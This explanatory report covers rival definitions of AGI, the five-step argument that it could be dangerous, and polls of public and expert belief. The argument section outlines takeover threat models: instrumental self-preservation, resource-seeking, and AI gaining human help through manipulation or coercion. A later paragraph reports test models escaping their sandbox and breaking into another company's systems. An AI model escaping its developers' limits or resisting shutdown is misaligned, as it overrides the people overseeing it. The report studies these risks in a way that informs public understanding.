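# Why the public and many experts misunderstand artificial general intelligence or reject the case that it is dangerous

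## What AGI means and why some researchers think it dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several large companies are trying to build it, and in September 2026 the president of one of them, OpenAI, told reporters that he thought it had arrived. Some researchers argue that such a system could escape human control and destroy humanity. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Other researchers with similar training and the same facts think the argument is wrong. The disagreement is partly substantive, but a surprising amount of it is about what "AGI" means.

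### From narrow AI to superintelligence

The founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence from the start. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts both predictions in *Science*. For decades, however, researchers produced only narrow AI, programs that each do one job. Examples include spam filters and Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

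In the early 2000s, some researchers who disliked this narrowing began to use the term "artificial general intelligence" to recall the older aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was pejorative because it implied that everyone else was wasting their time (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024).

Today's language models fit neither category well. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. After this has been repeated over an enormous quantity of text, human raters compare the model's answers, and developers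 use those preferences to train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Mitchell describes the process in an essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Unlike a spam filter, the resulting model can translate, write software and discuss the fall of Rome.

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Developers make one by connecting a language model to tools that let it search the web, run programs or fill in forms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court.

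Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. People often confuse the two, and the boundary between them depends on where one puts the top of the human range. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, counts Einstein's discovery of general relativity as human-level because a human did it. In his view, superintelligence would mean doing things no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

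### Four definitions, four verdicts

Hassabis gave that account in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, where he also gave a definition of AGI that is among the most demanding. OpenAI's charter has included its own definition since 2018. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts using a third definition, from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a fourth, intended to let people score AI systems against it.

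| Whose definition | Wording | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | A brilliant system that needs a person to direct each step |
| Hassabis, to Kantrowitz | "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", with physical skill on top | A system that solves any set problem but never originates a theory or a new kind of art |
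| Field's survey | "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", other abilities optional | A system that runs an office well and does science like a good student |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | A system that is superb at nine mental abilities and cannot form lasting memories |

A system that did better research than every living physicist and biologist, but was poor at everything else, including selling houses and teaching children, would count as AGI under the wording in Field's survey. It would not count under OpenAI's charter, because most paid work is not research. A second system might do payroll, legal drafting and customer service better than the staff do, without supervision, yet never have had an original scientific idea. It would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter but not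 under Hassabis's or Field's definition.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reported that Brockman believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's definition had also changed. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which drops the charter's tests of autonomy and paid work. Seven weeks later, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis still thought AGI was two to three years away. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity by itself. Brockman and Hassabis could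 therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Agreeing on one wording does not help much either. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risk and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed the writer Dean Ball's claim that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, met the definition in OpenAI's charter. She argued that people still did useful mental work that the model couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. The words "most" and "economically valuable" in the definition left room for both readings.

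Hendrycks and colleagues tried to close that kind of gap with a numerical score. They took ten mental abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, adapted the tests that psychologists give to people, and averaged the results, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in an average, strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing new memories would score 90%, even though it could not remember a user from one day to the next. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead plots a profile of ten faculties against a sample of people, so that a weak faculty stays visible. The profile is more informative than an average, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI.

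### Is the word still any use?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that the term "AGI" is no longer useful, because AI's uneven progress now forces people to choose between rival definitions. If AI had advanced smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, it is superhuman at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy, an unevenness often called "jaggedness". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd wrote that the systems of early 2026 knew more languages than any human being and did coding tasks of several hours at an expert's level, yet were worse than almost anyone at managing a job that ran past a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redo a bathroom.

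With a profile like that, AI can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Toner compares AGI to a cloud. From a distance, a loose term was good enough because everyone was looking in the same direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. So one speaker uses "AGI" to mean a good chatbot with tools, another to mean AI that could run civilization without people, and a third to mean an artificial human brain, including consciousness. Toner wants people to name the milestone they care about, such as AI that does all of AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to keep its power on. She still uses "superintelligence" because she thinks it is far enough away for a loose term to work.

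The events of that autumn support Toner's view, but commercial interest also adds to the confusion, because a vague term is useful to a company with something to sell. In January, Hassabis said in reply to a question about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thought it already had, after Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The argument that AGI is dangerous can be made without the term, so this vagueness does not make it wrong. It does make opinion research harder. Field notes that experts' answers in earlier surveys changed with the definition they were given, and members of the public who hear "AGI" without a definition have to supply their own.

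Mitchell also objects to how many AI researchers think of intelligence. She writes in *Science* that they treat it as the power to achieve goals, which a machine could have more or less of and could keep increasing. Most people who study minds see it instead as a bundle of general and specialised abilities, adapted to a particular way of life and dependent on a body and on other people. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". If this view is right, "far more intelligent than us" may not describe anything definite, and a machine may not be able to raise its own intelligence by rewriting its software, any more than people can by operating on their brains.

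Other academics draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards. Daily Nous quotes their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Marcus published a reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which argues that much of their case rests on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and that a high score on these is not the same as general intelligence.

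Uneven ability suggests that intelligence is more like a bundle of skills than a single quantity, which supports Mitchell's view. But her point is less reassuring than it might seem, because a system could be dangerous without any general intelligence in the psychologist's sense if it were good enough at the skills that matter in a contest, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

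### The argument for danger

Its proponents put the argument in many ways. Most versions have five steps.

1. AGI can be built. Human brains are physical objects that do intellectual work, so nothing in principle stops another physical object from doing it. The leading companies have made it their stated goal, and their forecasts have shortened: Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, before the two to three of October. Some researchers doubt that present methods can get there.

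2. It will pursue goals. "Goal" here means only an outcome towards which a system's actions steer, with no claim about feelings. Developers already train AI this way. They trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to win. They also have a commercial reason to build agents, because an assistant that finishes a job is worth more than one that gives advice about it. Critics reply that AI can stay a tool.

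3. Those goals may differ from what people intended. Making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend is the problem of alignment, and it can go wrong through the instructions or through the training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated bad instructions in 2014 with a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns the whole Earth into paper clips because nobody told it not to. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, imagines a machine that people ask to fix the climate and that releases a virus, humans being the main obstacle. Training can fail more quietly. Mitchell describes a real neural network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones with high accuracy, partly by looking for a ruler in the photograph. Doctors tend to measure the worrying ones. The developers wanted a cancer detector and had in part trained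 a ruler detector, and at first they did not notice.

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a machine clever enough to see what people really meant would not necessarily act on it. Learning more about locks makes a locksmith better at both letting people back into their homes and burgling them, but it doesn't determine which he does. Mitchell objects that in people, greater intelligence brings insight into what others intend and lets them adjust their conduct. Defenders of the thesis can accept that intelligence brings this insight and still deny that it ensures good goals, since a confidence trickster uses his understanding of his victims to cheat them.

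4. Most goals favour staying in operation and gaining resources. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. Take one woman who wants to open a bakery, another who wants to sail round the world and a third who wants to put her children through college. They have little in common, but all three want money and none of them wants to be in hospital. In the same way a machine that is to cure a disease, or make paper clips, will do neither once someone has switched it off, and will usually do more of either with more computers. It needs no fear of death for this. The philosopher Katja Grace, whom Mitchell quotes, finds the extreme version absurd, because hardly any human goal involves taking over the universe along the way. That is a fair description of people, though people also have no realistic means of doing it, and the argument concerns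 an agent that might.

5. A system more capable than people could prevail over them. Some researchers expect AGI to improve its own software and so pass quickly to superintelligence. Cotra has thought about what comes after that in unusually practical terms. Machines that killed everyone would be killing themselves too, unless they could first run the power stations, mine the quartz, etch the chips and build the robots that do all this. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked those abilities, that it might have them within five years, and that it more likely than not would within ten. She adds that AI systems might get human help by manipulation or coercion, or might take control while they still depended on people for physical work.

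Part of this argument has some basis in present systems. OpenAI says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it will need new alignment techniques as its models grow more powerful. Fried reports that in July 2026 the company disclosed that models in testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode shows that AI agents can cross limits that their developers set. One break-in does not establish whether they would do so to preserve themselves or to gain power, as the fourth step predicts.

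Because the conclusion needs all five steps, small differences of opinion about each step compound. Somebody who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 33% chance for the conclusion (0.8⁵). Somebody who gives each step 50% ends up with about 3%, roughly a tenth as much, though both might call every step plausible. The calculation is crude and leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people deliberately using AGI to do harm, which would raise the total.

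### What it takes to accept the risk

To share the worry about AGI, a person has to do five things, and can stop at any of them. First, they have to know what the term means, because someone who pictures a film robot or a bank's chatbot is judging a different claim. Second, they have to believe that AGI can be built. Third, they have to see why control might fail, which involves goals, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, the least familiar ideas in the argument. Fourth, they have to take a catastrophe of that size seriously, as something that could happen to actual people. Fifth, they have to trust the people giving the warning, since hardly anyone can check the reasoning against actual AI systems. That trust is hard to give when some of the warnings come from companies building the technology. OpenAI, one of the companies racing to build AGI, warns in its charter about a race "without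 time for adequate safety precautions".

Someone can stop at one of these points and still understand the argument. Mitchell, for example, explains Bostrom's and Bengio's thought experiments clearly and then gives reasons for doubting them. Conversely, a person who fears AGI because of *The Terminator* has reached the alarming conclusion without following any of the steps.

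## What the public knows about AGI and how worried it says it is

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, asked people in the street what AGI stands for. Writing as nablatheta in *My hobby*, he concluded that the share of the general public who knew would round down to zero. His test was casual, but surveys with proper samples mostly ask about chatbots, "AI" in general, or a future machine that the pollster describes, so readers have to infer from the answers what people think about AGI.

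### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults several multiple-choice questions about how AI works. They released the full data, which Mishra (2026) reviewed in *How do people think AI works?* Most respondents (86%) correctly said that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text.

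They knew much less about how it does this. Only 39% correctly answered that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in the answers to millions of questions. When asked how a chatbot responds to a question, 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, from patterns it has learned. The largest group, 45%, thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply.

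The database answer is somewhat understandable, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look everything up in a database will trust false answers. For the argument about AGI, the mistake about how these systems learn matters more. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules will reasonably suppose that programmers know the rules and can change them, and a system that only looked things up would have no goals to get wrong. The argument for danger starts from the fact that developers train these systems without fully knowing what the training produces. About two in five Americans understand training in the way the argument requires. Mishra's analysis doesn't cover whether those people are also more afraid.

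People who use AI do not seem to understand it better. Regular users were no more likely than everyone else to know what a chatbot does with a question (27% got it right), and they were slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means making things up. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a larger and more recent online survey of 5,154 adults, conducted in July and August 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents were then asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Their average score was 48%, when random guessing would be expected to score 50%. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%.

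In the Rutgers surveys, the share of people claiming to understand the basics grew from 50% in late 2024, but a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows no similar rise. In March 2026, 45% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, against 47% a year earlier.

A quiz that tests vocabulary can also make people look more ignorant than they are. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults and found that only about 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. Yet 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. Many people therefore understand the problem without knowing the term for it. Similarly, someone who has never heard of "AGI" might still have a decent idea of a machine that outthinks people.

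People seem to miss the causes of failure that they cannot see on the screen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, in which Waso goes wrong. In one, the user wants a list of African countries beginning with K for a trivia night. In another, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked which of 12 kinds of failure each scenario illustrated.

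The participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices about design and release, such as how they collect and use data. Volunteers on Prolific, a site where people do online tasks for money, are not a cross-section of the country and, if anything, are probably more familiar with chatbots than the general public. The finding bears on AGI because a misaligned goal would also begin during development. The skin-lesion network that had learned to look for rulers gave accurate answers, so nobody could have spotted the fault by reading them.

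### Superhuman AI and the people who warn about it

Gao avoided the vocabulary problem by describing superhuman AI to respondents and asking whether it would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25% of Americans said it would. When he asked again about half a year later, 35% did.

He also asked whether people could identify public figures. About 91% knew who Elon Musk was and 36% could say that Sam Altman was an entrepreneur, though a few people thought Altman was a musician, an actor or a congressman. Only 7% knew Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks and is perhaps the most prominent scientist to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton's warnings carry weight with journalists and politicians, but most of the public would need to be told who he is.

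Gao's figures need some caution. He does not name the pollster, because its terms of service forbid customers to publish results alongside its name, and he says readers will have to take his word that he didn't make the numbers up. The respondents were people who answer online polls for gift cards, and the results were reweighted to match the census. This is ordinary practice in the industry, but nobody can check the provider's record without knowing its name. The results are still useful because he asked the general public whether AGI is possible, whether it can be controlled and whether anyone should build it. More respectable pollsters have rarely asked about all three together.

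### The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

In September 2026 the risk from AI became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports his charge that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Musk and Altman endorsed it. President Trump dismissed talk of existential risk.

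Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Democratic voters were somewhat more worried than Republican voters, but majorities of both were worried.

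Some of the 17% of Americans who chose the top label presumably did so to express strong feeling, not because they expect human extinction. But many respondents were worried enough to favour giving up some of AI's further benefits: 48% said AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to carry on for the sake of the benefits.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about AI's scientific advances and feared for jobs.

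Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73% of American adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% said human beings using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Two percent volunteered that neither would do any harm, and 12% had no opinion.

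That second question changes how the first should be read. The argument about AGI concerns a system that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes, but the headline figure of 73% includes everyone who thinks a terrorist or a hostile government might use AI to kill people on a huge scale. Those people may be right to worry, but they may not have accepted, or even heard, the claim that an AI could itself be the adversary. The 33% figure is too low as a count of people worried about autonomous AI, though, because the forced choice leaves out people who fear both and think misuse will come first.

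In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% also supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In their own daily lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse.

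AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) in October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. A person can want this while thinking it will be fairly easy, just as most people want the government to keep drinking water clean.

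### Worry before the warnings

Polls that repeat an earlier question do not suggest that the news caused these numbers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so in February, seven months before Coxon resigned. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure after the warnings was 64%, close to Pew's and below YouGov's. The Pew and AP-NORC figures are not exactly comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as not sure while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone, but this difference would tend to raise AP-NORC's figure. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life had barely changed since March.

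Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. This looks like a longer drift with many causes, including jobs. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of people who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% by August 2026, also before the September news.

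None of these repeated questions concerns extinction, so the warnings may have raised that fear while leaving general unease unchanged. A comparison over a longer period comes from Britain. For *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) of Public First, the firm that later ran the Politico poll, surveyed 2,003 adults in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. Of those with an opinion, about half put it below 1%, and 27% put it at 10% or more. Including the don't-knows, 21% put it at 10% or more.

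British respondents' worries about advanced AI were also fairly mild by the standards of 2026. When shown a list of possible dangers, they most often picked unemployment (49%), then military robots (39%), while 29% picked an AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation. More people thought advanced AI would make them safer (32%) than less safe (18%).

The British public in 2023 was probably somewhat calmer than the American public in 2026, given what happened in between. But the countries differ and so do the survey questions, and the questions alone could account for a lot of the measured gap.

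### Fearing something most people don't think possible

When Gao gave people a list of risks from AI, 57% were worried about losing control of it, about the same as for job losses and lower wages (56%). This surprised him, because he had expected loss of control to strike people as weird and abstract. Yet at most 35% of Americans in his polls said that superhuman AI was possible. Even if all of them feared losing control, another 22% of the public must fear it without saying that superhuman AI can exist. That share rises to 32% if the 25% from mid-2025 is the right comparison.

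People can worry about "losing control of AI" without picturing a superhuman machine, which explains part of the puzzle raised by the two questions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 had escaped their developers' limits without being superhuman in any general sense. A fair number of people also believe their chatbot has a will of some kind, which could make them nervous about AI even without superintelligence. In a small sample of 353 Americans in September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that 37% thought their main assistant probably or definitely had intentions, while 47% thought it didn't.

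The people outside the 35% also don't necessarily think that superhuman AI is impossible. Gao says that a very large share of respondents were undecided on most of his questions about future technologies. People can worry about something precisely because they are unsure whether it is possible, just as they have a lump examined because it might be cancer.

The wording of the possibility question matters too, and Gao's result seems to be an outlier. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, a majority of American adults expected superhuman AI to be developed. In the British poll, only 13% said an AI could never be as smart as a human. The typical respondent expected human-level AGI in the 2030s, and 21% thought it had already arrived. However, "as smart as a human" is a lower bar than "superhuman", and "never" is a strong word. The Future of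 Life Institute also let people answer that governments or technical limits would prevent superhuman AI, which presents it as a real possibility from the start. The public's belief doesn't seem firm, since it ranges from a quarter of people to more than half within a single year, depending on who asks and how.

Questions about the danger vary just as much.

| Survey | What people had to answer | Result |
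|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico's poll in The Express Tribune, US, September 2026 | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Gao, US, 2025 or soon after | Which risks from AI worried them, from a list | 57% chose losing control |
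| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Whether human misuse or autonomous agents concerned them more | 33% chose agents |
| Dupont and colleagues, UK, March 2023 | Which risks from advanced AI worried them, from a list | 29% chose an attempt to take over or destroy civilisation |
| Dupont and colleagues, UK, March 2023 | How probable it is that AI causes extinction within 100 years | 21% said 10% or more |

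The wording "could potentially threaten" covers even very unlikely threats. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could still be concerned, given the stakes, and would count towards the 73%. If asked for a probability, the same person would count among the British sceptics without contradicting themselves.

The wording of a poll question can change people's answers about AI. On the separate issue of local data centres, the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, found that support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% once the question offered safety standards as an alternative. Polls also disagree on whether older or younger people worry more. AIPI found that concern rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over. Eom and colleagues found the opposite, with 57% of adults under 26 calling AI very or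 extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. They had first described AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, so their question may have measured something closer to distaste for present technology.

Timing explains much less of the gap between Gao's two figures. He published his results well before September 2026, so neither the resignation nor Amodei's essay can have caused it. But the share of people who thought superhuman AI was possible rose by ten points in about six months, and if that rise continued, the gap may have narrowed since.

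Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster says, probably plays only a small part in these results, though it is reasonable to suspect it when 91% of a sample endorses guardrails. In Gao's list, 57% worried about losing control, but only 37% worried about military use, and about as many worried about bias, inequality and mental health. People ticking boxes out of politeness would have ticked those too. Eom and colleagues also included several pairs of opposed statements. About 45% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Those figures add up to 80%, but they would have totaled well over 100% if people had been agreeing with everything. Similarly, 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

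Films are another, more plausible explanation. They have shown machines turning on their makers for decades, so audiences can picture "losing control of AI" more easily than "superhuman AI is possible". One of Gao's respondents, invited to add a risk of their own, asked how anyone could hide from a robot that is cleverer than humans and can see through walls. This resembles a film scene, although Gao thought it a shockingly accurate account of the difficulty. A vivid picture can frighten people who don't believe in it, as ghost stories do. But films cannot be the whole explanation, because Hollywood has also destroyed the world with asteroids, and people in the British poll worried clearly less about an asteroid strike than about AI. Something else made AI seem the likelier threat, and the flood of news about ChatGPT that month is an obvious candidate.

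The remaining explanation is that many people hold these beliefs too loosely for consistency to be a fair test. There is a good deal of support for it. On most of the statements that Eom and colleagues offered about AI's effects and morality, between a fifth and a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Some 65% thought generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, while 42% thought such systems can only do what humans tell them to do. Those two groups must overlap by at least 7% of the sample, and probably by much more. (The belief that AI only follows instructions matters enough to the argument to have its own section later.)

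Gao found the same thing on other subjects. He asked whether people would like to live forever in perfect health, and those who declined often cited overpopulation and inequality. When he asked them to assume both problems had been solved, their answers hardly changed, so the stated reasons had little influence on those answers. On AI, 75% called building superintelligence a bad idea and 6% a good one. When he asked instead about AI that recursively improves itself, opposition fell slightly, to 69%, and support doubled to 12%. Anyone who had followed the usual argument for danger should be at least as wary of self-improvement, because in that argument it is the route to superintelligence.

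The most likely explanation is that most people have a general feeling that AI is powerful, fast and in the wrong hands, and they consult that feeling separately for each question. They express it when asked whether they are worried. But it doesn't help them judge whether a superhuman machine is technically possible, so many people respond to that question with doubt or "not sure". Their worry can still be real, but a high percentage in a poll about extinction is poor evidence that people have accepted the argument that AI could cause it.

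In the British poll, Dupont and colleagues also asked people who thought extinction by AI highly unlikely why they thought so. Only 12% said that nobody would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years, while 61% said that something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first.

### Worry that people report only when someone asks

That second answer is about rank, the measure on which concern about AI has looked weakest. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, and how high people rank it, without prompting. A poll devoted to AI cannot measure salience because its questions prompt respondents to think about AI.

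In the 2023 British poll, people said how worried they were about a series of dangers over the next fifty years. A major international war worried 83%, nuclear war 79%, terrorism 78% and climate change 77%. AI worried 49%, while 46% were not worried about it. But AI came last, at 20%, when the pollsters asked which of the dangers posed a real risk of breaking down human civilisation. The order might well be different after the events of 2026.

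How loss of control over AI ranks against more familiar concerns depends on whether people have to choose between them. When AP-NORC asked about each government priority separately, roughly eight in ten people supported keeping AI under human control, and about as many supported protecting workers. About half supported promoting innovation, and slightly fewer supported competing with China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that when voters had to choose between concerns about economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy. It also found that around four in ten voters said AI made them feel worried, a lower share than three years before, which does not fit well with the Rutgers figure of half. The foundation is a think tank that generally favours technological development, while AIPI and the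 Future of Life Institute lean the other way, so their interests are worth keeping in mind when reading all three.

Open-ended questions are a better guide to what is on people's minds, since respondents have to choose the subject themselves. Dupont and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how they felt about AI. The replies they published mention brains going soft from lack of use, technology that favours the already privileged, and progress falling into the wrong hands. One person wrote that AI "can spiral out of control". The pollsters chose those replies and gave no count, so the examples only illustrate the range. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern about AI was jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

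This is probably partly because people see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of respondents thought AI very or extremely risky for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. Human extinction would kill the respondents too, so those who had it in mind should have rated the risks to society and to themselves nearly equally. About half of those who saw a grave risk to society did not see one to themselves, which suggests that they were thinking of harms to other people, such as lost jobs, fraud or fake videos.

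Politics gives a rough outside check on these findings. Two thirds of Gao's respondents did not associate existential risk from AI with either party, and the rest split evenly, as one would expect of an issue that few voters had heard politicians argue about. By October 2026 AI had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, though the only aspect Ortutay and Sanders name is data centres.

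## What AI researchers know and believe about the risk

Leo Gao, writing as nablatheta, reports that 24 of the 38 people he asked while walking around the NeurIPS conference in late 2024 (63%) knew what AGI stands for. NeurIPS is the largest gathering of AI researchers in the world, and he had told some friends beforehand that half the people there wouldn't know. Most of those who didn't know looked confused and didn't guess. A few tried "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence".

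Some people found this hard to believe, because OpenAI and DeepMind had talked openly about AGI for years while producing many NeurIPS papers. One sceptic suspected that many of those who "didn't know" were dismissing a term they associated with hype. Another said they would probably have answered no just to see what the questioner would say next. Gao replied that he had asked what the letters stand for, not what AGI means, so someone who thinks the concept is nonsense could still have answered. He thought those who said no seemed puzzled rather than scornful, and he had left out two people who said yes and then walked away.

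This mostly answers the objection, though even a few dismissive people among the 14 would change the result noticeably. With a sample of 38, the true share could also be anywhere from about 47% to 77% through chance alone. Gao asked again in 2025, with 115 people, but the percentage in his essay is from the first round.

### What 111 experts had heard of

A researcher can spend a career improving image recognition without needing the acronym AGI. Knowing the main ideas in the argument that AGI is dangerous matters more, and Field tested whether researchers knew them in a survey published in January 2025.

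Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people emailed had published machine-learning papers at NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Field also sent the survey to AI safety researchers on the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. Of the respondents who gave their occupation, 73 were academics, 18 worked in industry, 10 worked on AI safety and 9 did something else.

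Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Everyone had some knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, and nearly everyone knew logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Respondents were less familiar with the other six.

| Concept | What it means | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
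|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Markov random fields | Probability models that map which variables depend directly on which | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples | 43% |
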